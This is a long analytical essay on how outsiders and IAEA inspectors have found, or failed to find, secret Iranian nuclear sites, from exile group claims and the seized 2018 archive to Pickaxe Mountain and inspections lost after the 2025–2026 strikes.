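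Jeffrey Lewis, who had long disputed the group's claim to have discovered Natanz, checked the new story with several colleagues. In *Overview*, the opening part of a case study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Lewis says Google Earth had 30 free images of the site, seven of them from 2004 to 2008, when Iran was supposedly building the plant. The ground there is flat, so the builders would have had to dig a pit, put up the halls and bury them, as Iran did at Natanz. Lewis found no sign of this in any of the images. This absence is the best evidence against the underground halls, because such a pit takes a long time to dig and fill and leaves disturbed earth behind.

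Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, looked for other things an underground plant ought to have. He found no electrical substation, no tunnel entrance for trucks and no patches of bare ground in winter where warm exhaust air had melted the snow. Their absence is strong evidence against a production plant but weaker evidence against a small research facility, which would need less power and air. He also noted that more than a dozen images, taken over ten years, showed no motor vehicles on the grounds. This carries almost no weight, because the card factory must have had deliveries and visitors, and the images didn't show those either.

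The layout of the halls also looked wrong for centrifuges. The researcher Tamara Patton had built three-dimensional models of known centrifuge facilities in Iran and North Korea. Lewis argues in *Computer Aided Modeling* that, compared with those facilities, the four halls left too little room for the control systems and the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the machines and draws it off. This suggests the halls weren't meant for centrifuges but doesn't rule it out, because Iran had already changed the size of its cascades to fit the space at Fordow.

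The group's picture of a door did the most damage to its credibility. An enrichment site doesn't need a special door to block radiation, because uranium gives off mainly alpha particles, which a couple of sheets of paper can stop. The doors at Natanz are ordinary. Analysts soon found the same picture on the website of GMP, an Iranian firm that makes vault doors. The group released its own copy to show that it had not downloaded the picture, but the full image includes windows, so the door was not underground when it was photographed. The file contained no location, but its encoding and the software used to process it matched GMP's promotional pictures, as Lewis explains in *Metadata*. Analysts then used satellite images to identify the firm's warehouse, where the door had probably stood.

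In a statement that the blogger warpony2310 (2015) reposted in *Iran regimes hysteric reaction to NCRI*, the group still insisted that the door was one of those installed at Lavizan-3 and demanded immediate access for the IAEA. GMP could in principle have sold such a door to anyone after photographing it, but a catalogue picture is not evidence of what lies under Matiran.

Finally, Lewis found a European contractor who had uploaded four GPS traces of his trips to the site to OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers build from their own journeys. *Civil Data* dates the traces to February 2013, though Lewis gives 2014 elsewhere. The group had described a restricted military zone with roadblocks, but the time stamps showed no long stops at checkpoints. The contractor confirmed by email that the site made identity documents and that foreign contractors were often in the building. Foreign delegations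 had also toured it in 2011 and 2013.

No inspector searched the site, and visitors to the card factory might not have known about a sealed basement. But for the claim to be true, Iran would have had to dig the halls without leaving a mark on the surface and then invite foreigners to work above them. The US government said it did not believe the claim, and according to Lewis the story faded almost immediately.

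### Right place, wrong purpose

Many of the claims held up less well than the one about Lashkar Ab'ad but better than the one about Lavizan-3. In September 2010 the group described tunnels in the mountains near Abyek, west of Tehran. The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Iran Building Secret Nuclear Enrichment Site* (2010) gives the project's code name as 311, its cost so far as 100 million dollars, and the size of its three halls as 200 metres long and 16 to 20 metres wide each. The halls would total roughly 10,000 square metres, enough for the "several thousand centrifuges" the group mentioned if each machine took up one square metre, as analysts had assumed for Natanz.

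The tunnels could also hold missiles. A US official told Reuters that the government had known about the site for years and had "no reason at this point to think it's nuclear", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Finding Iran's Next Centrifuge Site* (2010). The Institute for Science and International Security's *ISIS Analysis of New Covert Uranium Enrichment Plant Construction Claims* (2010) concluded that the evidence presented was not enough to determine the site's purpose, and that only anonymous sources linked these particular tunnels to centrifuges.

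The people most likely to leak such a project may not know its purpose. A contractor knows the dimensions of the tunnel, and a clerk may know the budget and the front company's name, but neither needs to be told what will go into the halls. Iran says Fordow began as a general shelter and was reassigned later. If that is true, the purpose may not even be settled while the digging is under way. The exiles' sources at Natanz also seem not to have known what the site was for.

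The group wants to replace the government it accuses, so it has a reason to fill gaps in the evidence with the most alarming answer. The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *NCRI to Reveal New Information on Iran Regime's Terror Network* (2026) calls the organisation a parliament-in-exile working for a new republic. Its announcements also tend to come at awkward moments for diplomacy. It made the Lavizan claim in 2004, days after Iran agreed with three European governments to freeze enrichment, the Damavand claim weeks after Rouhani's election as president, and the Lavizan-3 claim during the final stages of the talks on a nuclear deal. When the Rainbow Site claim appeared shortly before a round of talks with the United States, Iran's foreign minister complained that such images came out "like clockwork" (Iran International's *Iran calls report on alleged secret nuclear weapons site politically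 motivated* (2025)). The timing suggests that the group chooses when to publish for political effect, but the claims could still be true, since a true claim would be just as useful to it.

Precise detail is not much evidence that a claim is true, either. Prasad and Cirincione pointed out that Iraqi exiles had made equally detailed claims about Saddam Hussein's weapons, and that none proved true.

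Intelligence services may also use the group to publish things they prefer not to say themselves. The statement on Damavand, reproduced in USIP's *Secret Nuclear Facility*, cited "50 sources in various parts of the regime" but named no specific nuclear purpose for the tunnels. Hibbs (2013), in *Nooks and Crannies in Iran*, thought the information likely came from people connected to foreign agencies. He had heard that Western governments were watching about a dozen places where Iran might put a centrifuge plant, and he suggested that they wanted Iran to know it. He admitted that he had no facts about the site itself. By contrast, Lopez's *Iran desert nuclear plan*, a sympathetic account of the group's recent claims, says the MEK's network probably keeps Israel informed.

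Either arrangement is a problem for inspectors. If a member state tells them about a tunnel and the exiles then announce it too, the inspectors may appear to have two sources when they have only one.

### What inspectors can learn from the record

The group defends its record by saying that hardly anyone has tested its claims. In September 2005 Jafarzadeh reviewed more than 20 allegations by the Iranian opposition and said that, for about half of them, the IAEA had either not investigated or had tried and been refused by Iran, according to the Iran Policy Committee's *Press Conference with Patrick Clawson, Alireza Jafarzadeh, Paul Leventhal, and Raymond Tanter* (2005). This is a fair reason not to count the unchecked claims as false, but it does not show that they are true.

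Of the 11 claims in the table, two were at least partly right, two were wrong or probably wrong, and seven are unresolved. The group's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 18 percent, if all seven unresolved claims were false, to 82 percent, if all were true. That range is too wide to be useful. Both successes also date from 2003. Iran has had more than two decades since then to find the group's informants, so even a perfect record from that year would be a poor guide to a claim made in 2025.

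In 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security wrote that many of the group's assertions about secret sites had proved "unsubstantiated, exaggerated, or wrong". It still thought the IAEA would be justified in asking to visit a range of tunnels, perhaps including the one near Abyek, because Iran had announced ten future enrichment plants and would not say where they were. Such a request would not depend on the exiles' credibility.

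How much effort a tip deserves depends partly on how easily someone can test it. The Lavizan-3 claim was easy to test because the group had described large halls under flat ground in a city, and free images covered the years of supposed construction. The same method would not have worked on a small workshop like Kalaye Electric. At Abyek, images could confirm that the tunnels existed but not what they were for. Inspectors have to get inside sites like these, which means asking Iran for access.

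Chasing a false lead can waste months, even when the lead comes from professional analysts with good satellite images. In 1998 American satellites photographed a large underground project at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, which had agreed four years earlier to freeze its nuclear programme. The unit doing the digging had also built tunnels at the country's main nuclear centre, and some US military analysts thought the project might be a secret reactor. Someone leaked this to the *New York Times* before the intelligence agencies had reached a judgement. The Clinton administration ordered a review of its whole North Korea policy and negotiated for access to the site. American inspectors eventually found that it was suitable for neither a reactor nor a plant to extract plutonium. Lewis believes the lost months contributed to the administration's failure to conclude a missile agreement before it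 left office, though that is hard to prove.

Publicity can stop a secret plant from being built even if no inspector visits. Hibbs argued that if Iran had ever considered putting a nuclear plant at Damavand, the announcement had probably ended the idea, because everyone would now be watching the mountain. Inspectors could not tell such a success from a false alarm, since the tunnels would contain no centrifuges in either case.

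## The archive Israel seized in 2018 and the sites it led to

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents raided a warehouse in a suburb of Tehran and took part of Iran's files on its past nuclear weapons work. The date comes from *Iran Nuclear Archive* (2019), a seminar notice from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the seizure on 30 April and used the files to argue that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran rested on lies.

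The fullest account by outsiders is *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019), by six researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center whom Israeli intelligence officials briefed for a day in January 2019. It reports that Israel took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs, including photographs and videos. Israeli officials estimated that this was a fifth of the archive. They said Iran had organised the records in 2015 and 2016, as talks on the nuclear deal were ending, and kept them in shipping containers on flatbed trailers so that it could move them immediately.

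### How far outsiders could check the documents

Israel gave complete copies of the archive to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France. It gave selected documents to journalists and to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), which had published the first pictures of Natanz. The IAEA waited months for its full copy. Only cleared staff from nuclear-armed states may read the parts that contain weapon designs.

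The Belfer researchers acknowledged that they saw only what Israel chose to show them and that none of them read Farsi or specialised in authenticating documents. They also could not rule out that the archive held papers favourable to Iran. They still thought there was "a convincing case that the archive is real", because the documents were so detailed and agreed so well with the public record. Agreement with the public record is limited evidence, since a forger would have studied that record too. Iran's UN mission called it "laughably absurd" that Iran would leave sensitive papers in a random warehouse.

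The IAEA ran better tests, using evidence that Israel did not control, and describes them in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), its 31 May report to its Board. Its analysts matched photographs taken on the ground against commercial satellite images, in one case by the shape of the mountains, and inspectors later compared the photographs with what they saw on site. The analysts also compared a laboratory analysis of uranium metal, which they had on file, with results that Iran had supplied in 2003, and concluded that the metal came from Iran's own experiments. Inspectors then found processed uranium particles at all three sites they sampled.

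The report does not identify the source of the photographs. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) says that the IAEA has the whole archive. Iran complained on 3 June that the findings on the sites came entirely from Israeli material, in a note the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). So the IAEA very probably got the photographs from Israel, and the checks support the archive's credibility.

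The archive is useful mainly for its claims about places and materials, because nobody outside Iran can check its claims about who ordered what in the same way. According to Arnold and colleagues, the documents describe a programme called Amad, which was to build five weapons of 10 kilotons each and carry out an underground test. One document records approval by a committee that at the time included President Khatami and Hassan Rouhani. Iran halted the large-scale work in late 2003, but the programme's leaders arranged to continue some research, partly in the open with civilian explanations and partly in secret. By then Iran had apparently finished a weapon design and was preparing to manufacture it, although it had hardly any centrifuges running. If the documents are genuine, the IAEA was wrong to conclude in 2015 that the work never got beyond feasibility studies and the acquisition of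 some relevant skills.

### Fordow's original purpose

One photograph in the archive shows support buildings for a centrifuge plant in a project called Al Ghadir. Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019), in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, identify the plant as Fordow and date the picture to 2004 or earlier. They write in the *Summary of Report* that construction began as early as 2002 and that Iran was building the plant to make weapon-grade uranium for the Amad programme.

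According to NTI, Iran said in 2009 that it began converting an existing shelter at Fordow in the second half of 2007, while the United States dated the start of construction to 2006. The archive supports what Western governments said about the site's purpose, but it shows that the project began about four years earlier than they said. It also contradicts the Iranian officials who argued in 2009 that the odd size of the cascades proved the tunnels were not dug for enrichment.

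ISIS also concluded from the documents that Iran meant the plant to make enough material for one or two weapons a year, the same figure White House officials had given. Making that much with Iran's first-generation centrifuges required starting from LEU, and according to Albright and colleagues, Iran planned to feed Fordow with LEU from Natanz.

The satellite images had not revealed any of this. ISIS already had images from 2004 when it dated the start of the enrichment plant to 2006 or 2007, and it chose an earlier date only after it had documents that explained the purpose of the early digging.

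The archive is weaker evidence of what Iran intended in 2009. Its documents mostly stop around 2006. The outside of the site changed little between 2004 and mid-2006, which fits the late-2003 order to halt large-scale work. Albright and his co-authors believe the project continued in secret after the halt and kept its original aim. That is plausible, because Iran told nobody about the plant when building resumed. But Iran could also have revived a half-finished weapons plant as a backup for Natanz, while keeping the option of using it for a bomb later.

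The earlier date changes the legal argument slightly. If Iran ordered the plant in 2002, it did so before accepting Modified Code 3.1 in February 2003. But the modified rule also requires a state to supply design information during construction, so Iran would have owed the IAEA a report on Fordow from early 2003, four years before it tried to withdraw from the rule.

### Turquzabad, step by step

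On 27 September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was keeping equipment and material from the weapons programme in another warehouse, in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. Israel may have found this warehouse separately from the archive. The Belfer researchers discussed the warehouse with Israeli officials, but saw no evidence about it beyond what was in the speech.

Iran had already begun to clear the site. According to the IAEA, the clearing lasted from July 2018 to February 2019. Arnold and his co-authors suggest that Netanyahu's April announcement about the archive may have warned Iran that Israel knew about this warehouse too.

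The IAEA started watching Turquzabad on commercial satellite images after the speech, but at first it could not confirm the claim and did not approach Iran. From early November the images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground. In January 2019 the agency asked Iran whether it had ever kept nuclear material there, and Iran said no. Inspectors took their samples on 22 February, almost five months after the speech.

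The samples contained natural uranium particles of a kind that chemical conversion produces. Later analysis also found particles of low-enriched uranium, some enriched to as much as 18 percent, and the IAEA says it does not know where those came from. The agency concluded that Iran had used the site between 2009 and 2018 to store nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both.

Iran first described Turquzabad as a scrapyard that might have received an old piece of equipment from the uranium plant at Bandar Abbas. Inspectors checked and found that uranium from Bandar Abbas contains characteristic impurities that the Turquzabad particles lack. In March 2022 Iran said it had ruled out every explanation except sabotage, meaning that someone had planted the uranium.

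Inspectors had noticed an unusual number of security cameras at one warehouse, so they asked whether the cameras had filmed the saboteurs. Iran replied that it had installed them only after Netanyahu's speech. The IAEA says that photographs from before the speech, some of them in Iranian media, show the cameras. Iran denies that such photographs exist, and the IAEA's report does not reproduce them, so an outsider can't tell who is right.

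In May 2025 Iran presented what it called evidence of a sabotage network of Iranians and foreigners, including official documents, Western media reports and printouts of two emails. The IAEA was not persuaded. Its best reason for doubting sabotage was a recent finding that some of the Turquzabad particles have the same proportions of uranium-234 and uranium-236 as metal that Iran made at its Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in the 1990s. Uranium-236 forms in reactors and is practically absent from nature, so the match helps identify where the particles came from. To fake it, a saboteur would have needed uranium from that laboratory or from the foreign batch that supplied it. A capable intelligence service might conceivably have managed this, but it would have been much harder than scattering uranium dust from any source. Iran replied that it had never heard about the match before, and the IAEA concedes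 that it had told Iran only recently.

The containers' contents are still unaccounted for. Iran says it cut up all the containers for scrap, and in April 2025 it showed the IAEA a video of how quickly this can be done. The IAEA thinks some containers were moved intact in 2018 to a place it has not identified.

### Lavizan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan

After the 2004 visit to Lavizan-Shian, the razed research centre in Tehran, inspectors had no proof that anyone had used uranium there. In 2019 the IAEA found signs that someone in Iran had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003, and it later traced the work to Lavizan-Shian. It believes that Iran made small neutron sources there, which start the chain reaction in a weapon when an explosion compresses them. It also believes that Iran tested them at least twice, in February and July 2003. The second test came after the exiles had named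 the site that May.

The IAEA estimates that the centre had about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal, which came from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory. In 2003 Iran had admitted to the laboratory's experiments. The IAEA sealed the waste from them but could not accurately measure the uranium in it, and had to rely on Iran's figure. In 2014 the IAEA re-examined that figure and judged any discrepancy to be within measurement error.

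Then in March 2022 Iran dissolved the leftover metal and waste at the Esfahan conversion plant, and the IAEA could finally measure it. The tank held more uranium than Iran had shipped there, and Iran said some had been in it already. Inspectors could work out how much came from each source because only the laboratory's uranium contained uranium-236. If the mixture had nine-tenths of the laboratory's usual level, for example, a tenth of the uranium must have come from elsewhere. After subtracting the extra uranium, they found that the laboratory's waste held less than Iran had declared in 2003, and the gap was far larger than measurement error could explain.

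The seals show only that nobody removed uranium after 2003, though Iran cites them as proof that nothing is missing. They could not correct a false figure that Iran had supplied before the IAEA applied the seals. The missing metal, which may be in addition to the 10 kilograms, was concealed by an entry on Iran's list that inspectors had checked repeatedly.

Varamin was a pilot plant that processed uranium ore between 1999 and 2003, and probably a little uranium gas as well. In late 2003 and early 2004, Iran took its contents away in 13 containers and knocked down most of the buildings. The IAEA thinks the containers ended up at Turquzabad. It asked Iran about Varamin in 2019 and took samples there in September 2020, which contained processed uranium more than 16 years after the demolition. Iran says Varamin produced sodium sulphate, and that the IAEA's failure to find any does not prove otherwise.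 Iran also objects that the IAEA traced the containers to Turquzabad with a single poor satellite image, but the IAEA says samples from the two sites support the link.

Varamin also partly answers Barzashka and Oelrich's objection that Fordow would have needed a secret supply of uranium gas. Iran had built a small conversion plant there and planned a production-scale one, though the IAEA has no information that Iran built the larger plant.

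The third site, near Abadeh, is an explosives range that the IAEA calls Marivan. The agency believes that in 2003 Iran carried out four tests there with full-size hemispherical implosion systems, which squeeze the core of a weapon, and prepared to measure neutrons in later tests. Iran started demolishing buildings at Marivan in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told it about the particles at Turquzabad. Iran refused inspectors access in January 2020 but granted it that August. Inspectors found particles of depleted uranium in the support area but could not enter the control bunker on the range, and Iran demolished the bunker a few months later. Iran says scavengers took down the support buildings for their iron, that bomb-disposal teams used the bunker as cover, and that the particles may date from foreign mining in the 1960s and 1970s.

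### The IAEA's findings and Iran's reply

In its May 2025 report, the IAEA drew two main conclusions about different sets of sites. The first was that Lavizan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). The second was that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and related activities at Lavizan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The IAEA could not tell whether Iran had used up that material, mixed it into declared stocks or still had it outside safeguards. It found no credible sign that such a programme was continuing. In June the Board declared Iran in non-compliance, and its resolution accused Iran of having "sanitized locations", according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance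 resolution*.

Iran replied that the case rested on "fabricated data provided by the Zionist regime", that the IAEA had not shown it documents supporting several new claims, and that the Board had closed the whole subject in 2015. The last objection is weak. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* explains that the agency was trying to account for nuclear material, which is its job however old the material is, and had not reopened the inquiry into weapons work.

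Parts of the report could be fabricated, since outsiders can't verify the dates of the neutron-source tests or the account of drilling at Lavizan-Shian, and Israel had an obvious motive. But forgery can't explain the uranium in the ground, which is presumably why Iran also alleges sabotage. For Iran's explanation to hold, both allegations would have to be true, and at Varamin the saboteurs would have had to choose a site that Iran itself had largely demolished in 2004. The evidence for the shortfall at the laboratory doesn't depend on Israel, because inspectors measured it from material Iran had declared.

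### Years between activity and discovery

The table shows the number of years from the start of each activity to the year outsiders identified it. For the Parchin tunnel, which Iran dug as a place to make uranium weapon parts, the count starts at the 2003 halt because it is unclear when the tunnel was dug.

| Site | Activity | Identified | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varamin | Uranium processing, 1999–2003 | 2019 | 20 years |
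| Lavizan-Shian | Work with uranium metal, 2002–2003 | 2019 | 17 years |
| Marivan | Implosion tests, 2003 | 2019 | 16 years |
| Parchin tunnel | Dug before the 2003 halt | 2018 | At least 15 years |
| Turquzabad | Storage, 2009–2018 | 2018 | 9 years |
| Fordow | Construction from about 2002 | 2009 | 7 years |

Some of these places were already partly known. The exiles had named Lavizan-Shian, and the IAEA had reported one large explosive experiment at Marivan by 2015. Israel and the United States knew of a tunnel at Parchin but had not recognised it as nuclear. Iran had bought the equipment for the tunnel but never installed it, so there was little to show what it was for.

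Most of the missed sites were small or empty, or had a purpose that was not visible from above. Iran also took care to leave few traces. It practised casting weapon parts with tungsten, apparently because uranium would have contaminated the workshops. According to Israeli officials, the archive contains evidence that Iran had penetrated the IAEA and sometimes knew in advance what inspectors would ask or where they wanted to go. In its 2025 report, the IAEA complained that Iran had been collecting and studying the agency's confidential documents.

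More legal rights alone would not have led inspectors to Varamin. Iran voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003, so inspectors had wider access while Iran was pulling the plant down. They had no reason to go there, so they did not ask.

Arnold and his co-authors write that intelligence agencies and inspectors had missed important weapons work but had found nearly all of Iran's efforts to produce nuclear material, the hardest part of making a bomb. Varamin, a pilot plant that the IAEA raised with Iran four months after they published, is an exception, though it was too small to supply an enrichment programme for long.

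The list is probably incomplete. Albright and colleagues count roughly 15 other major Amad sites that appear in the archive but are not assessed in the IAEA's report, and about four-fifths of the archive stayed in Tehran.

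## Underground sites without inspectors in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) quotes the letter, which said that Iran "intends to establish" the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant at the site of its Nuclear Reactors Fuel Company. The design information was ready, but inspectors would have to read it at the plant. They planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day and the IAEA cancelled the visit.

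### A declared plant that inspectors can't locate

Iran did not declare Natanz or Fordow while it was building them. The Isfahan plant is one of its 22 declared nuclear facilities, but no inspector has ever seen it. In November 2025 the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's precise location, whether it contained nuclear material, or whether the attacks had affected it.

The IAEA asked again on 6 February 2026. Iran answered that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and did not offer a visit. The IAEA then proposed to examine the design papers elsewhere, such as at the Atomic Energy Organization's headquarters in Tehran, which would have avoided the danger of entering a bombed site. The IAEA still did not receive the papers.

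In its first letter, in June 2025, Iran wrote about a plant it meant to establish, but its answer eight months later implied that there had already been something to bomb. These could both be true if Iran was fitting out an existing hall. The IAEA can't check Iran's claim with satellite images because it doesn't know which building or tunnel to look at.

*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a Reuters dispatch published by CNA, describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026. The agency still did not know the plant's location or status, or whether it held uranium. According to the dispatch, diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets in June 2025, though a senior diplomat said its whereabouts were still unknown.

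The reporting rules did not help because Iran had stopped applying Modified Code 3.1 in February 2021, again without the IAEA's consent. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol at the same time. The IAEA says Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and this type of safeguards agreement that does not apply Modified Code 3.1.

### What the strikes did to the inspectors' knowledge

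The United States joined Israel's attacks on 22 June by striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel's attacks continued until 24 June. The attackers already knew where the enrichment plants were. Inspectors had been inside Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, and American analysts had studied Fordow since 2009. Nothing public shows that the attackers used information from inspections.

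The IAEA had to judge the damage from commercial satellite images. It reported direct hits on the underground halls at Natanz. It was more cautious about Fordow, where it "expected" very significant damage. Before the attacks, the three plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges.

The more serious loss of knowledge concerns uranium. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. This material needs very little further work. Enriching it to 90 percent, with tails at 20 percent, takes 1.75 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of product, and the separative work formula gives

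$$\frac{\text{SWU}}{P} = 1.758 + 0.75 \times 0.832 - 1.75 \times 0.081 \approx 2.2$$

compared with 193 SWU when the plant starts from natural uranium. The whole stock would yield about 250 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, enough for ten weapons at 25 kilograms each.

Enriching enough of this stock for one weapon would take about 56 SWU. A single cascade of 164 first-generation centrifuges, each performing 0.9 SWU a year, could in the ideal case do that in four and a half months. At one square metre per machine, the cascade would need about 164 square metres, whereas the halls at Natanz cover some 60,000. A secret enrichment plant that started from this stock could therefore be far smaller than Fordow and much harder to find. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build the weapon.

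Nobody outside Iran has verified where its stock of enriched uranium is since the attacks began. On 13 June 2025 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer. In February 2026 the IAEA confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 60 percent in the tunnels at Isfahan, and said it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The vehicles could have been removing uranium, delivering equipment or bringing earth to block the tunnel.

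Reuters reported at the time, in a story carried by ThePrint, that the IAEA and Western powers believed most of the stock was intact. Grossi said in March that he thought a significant amount was still in the tunnels. These are reasonable guesses based on where the uranium used to be. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a formal report of 4 June, says the agency can't provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of HEU within a month, but by November 2026 it had gone 17 months without checking any of this material.

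The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement after the Board passed a resolution in November demanding more information. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* quotes Araghchi as saying that the resolution had disrupted cooperation, although the IAEA had reported before the vote that Iran was granting only some of the visits the agency requested. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities unaffected by the bombing, and none of the damaged ones.

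On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a war that was still going on in November. Inspectors stopped work and have since returned only to the Bushehr power plant. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) says there have been no major strikes on Iranian nuclear sites since June 2025. But the IAEA's June 2026 report records some damage in March to entrance buildings at the underground Natanz plant and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. It also records severe damage to the heavy water plant near Arak. The agency learned of this damage from Iran's letters and commercial images.

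### The mountain south of Natanz

Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, which Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, is about 2 kilometres south of the Natanz plant. Iran has been digging tunnels there since 2020. According to Arab News' *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?*, inspectors have never visited the site, and the June 2025 strikes did not hit it. The article also cites analysts' estimates that parts of the site lie 80 to 100 metres under granite, potentially deeper than Fordow.

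*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses images from 2020 to 9 August 2026. It found more traffic on the site's roads in 2026 than in any earlier year. Workers had raised and hardened the tunnel entrances, paved the internal roads, flattened or removed the heaps of excavated rock, and put up a security perimeter. The analysts concluded that the work had moved from digging to "probable internal construction".

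As at Fordow, none of these features is specific to centrifuges. Once a tunnel is dug, work shifts from digging to fitting it out, whatever its purpose, and a state at war has reason to reinforce any tunnel.

Iran says the Pickaxe Mountain site is for making centrifuges. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of its Atomic Energy Organization, announced an underground assembly plant near Natanz in 2020. The CSIS analysts quoted in NDTV's *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) think this may still be the plan. They also think Iran could be preparing to enrich its 60 percent uranium there, or to move in weapons-related work such as the metallurgy it lost at Isfahan. Arab News says the site could be used to store enriched uranium. It could also simply be a protected shelter. CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) reports that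 Western intelligence suspects an undeclared enrichment plant, but gives no evidence beyond the images.

The mountain's absence from Iran's declared list does not settle the question. A workshop that handles no uranium would normally be left off. Under the old Code 3.1, which Iran has in effect gone back to, an unfinished enrichment plant would normally be left off too, as Natanz was in 2002.

An assembly plant made more sense in 2020, when a working enrichment plant next door could use the centrifuges. With Natanz badly damaged, Iran has less use for an assembly plant there unless it plans to rebuild Natanz or run centrifuges inside the mountain. That makes enrichment somewhat more likely than it was. The site could also do both, because a hall where technicians assemble and test thousands of centrifuges would have room for one cascade.

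Israeli intelligence has claimed that Iran moved centrifuges and parts into Pickaxe Mountain in the autumn of 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this. If the claim is true, the machines might be there to be assembled, stored or used. Weiss (2026), in *Satellite images show construction surge at Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site*, reports that analysts took the continuing construction as a sign that the site was not yet fully operational for enrichment. They are probably right about a large plant, but continuing construction is weaker evidence against a small one, like the cascade that was already running at Natanz in early 2003.

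Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, agreed in September 2025 that images could not show what was happening inside, and called for IAEA inspectors to verify the site's purpose. CSIS pointed out that his government was keeping those inspectors out. A year later, the inspectors still had not entered.

Images are more useful for checking whether construction is under way. In July 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank critical of Iran, used them to argue that the work was continuing in breach of a memorandum between Iran and the United States (*Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026)). Outsiders can verify a promise to stop construction from photographs of trucks and roads, but someone has to go inside a finished tunnel to verify a promise not to enrich there.

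*Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports more tunnels, at a buried site near Behjatabad in central Iran. This is not the Behjatabad near Abyek that the exiles named in 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security dated the first visible work to December 2025 and noted that the site is midway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, about 62 kilometres from each. The location is weak evidence of a nuclear purpose, because many other things lie between two places that far apart. Another analyst, Sam Lair, thought the entrances looked like those of Iranian missile bases but that it was too early to tell.

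### Whether exposure restrained Iran or taught it to hide

Exposing Natanz and Fordow probably made it possible to limit what Iran did there. From January 2016 to May 2019, inspectors checked that Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal, which they could not have done at plants they didn't know about. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran abandoned its limits in stages from 2019. When Israel and the United States later attacked, they were able to destroy or badly damage all three plants because they knew where the plants were. Iranian officials have said the damage stopped the country from enriching uranium. According to a November report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites.

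That evidence covers only the sites people are watching. A government that had given up on Natanz and started again elsewhere would also leave the ruins alone. The strikes destroyed most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, but they ended near-daily inspections, so the attackers lost track of the uranium Iran had already enriched.

Iran blames the attackers for that loss. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that holding Iran responsible for the disruption of monitoring reverses cause and effect. Iran had told the agency in February that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations" while military threats continued. Grossi replied that Iran could not make its legal obligations conditional on the removal of perceived threats.

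The attacks seem to reward concealment. The attackers bombed every enrichment plant that inspectors were visiting but left alone a mountain that inspectors had never entered. Even proving that the mountain is a centrifuge workshop might not protect it, because the attackers also bombed centrifuge workshops in June 2025. An Iranian official who told the IAEA where the Isfahan plant or the uranium was would have to assume that an attacker might find out too.

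The mountain was probably spared because the plant under it was deep and unfinished. It was not a secret, since Iran had announced an underground plant near Natanz in 2020 and anyone could buy pictures of the digging. Foreign intelligence agencies had found Fordow before inspectors did, so inspections did not put it on the target list. Shutting inspectors out later also does little to hide a site they already know. Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to them in February 2021, and four years later the attackers still knew to hit Karaj and Tehran.

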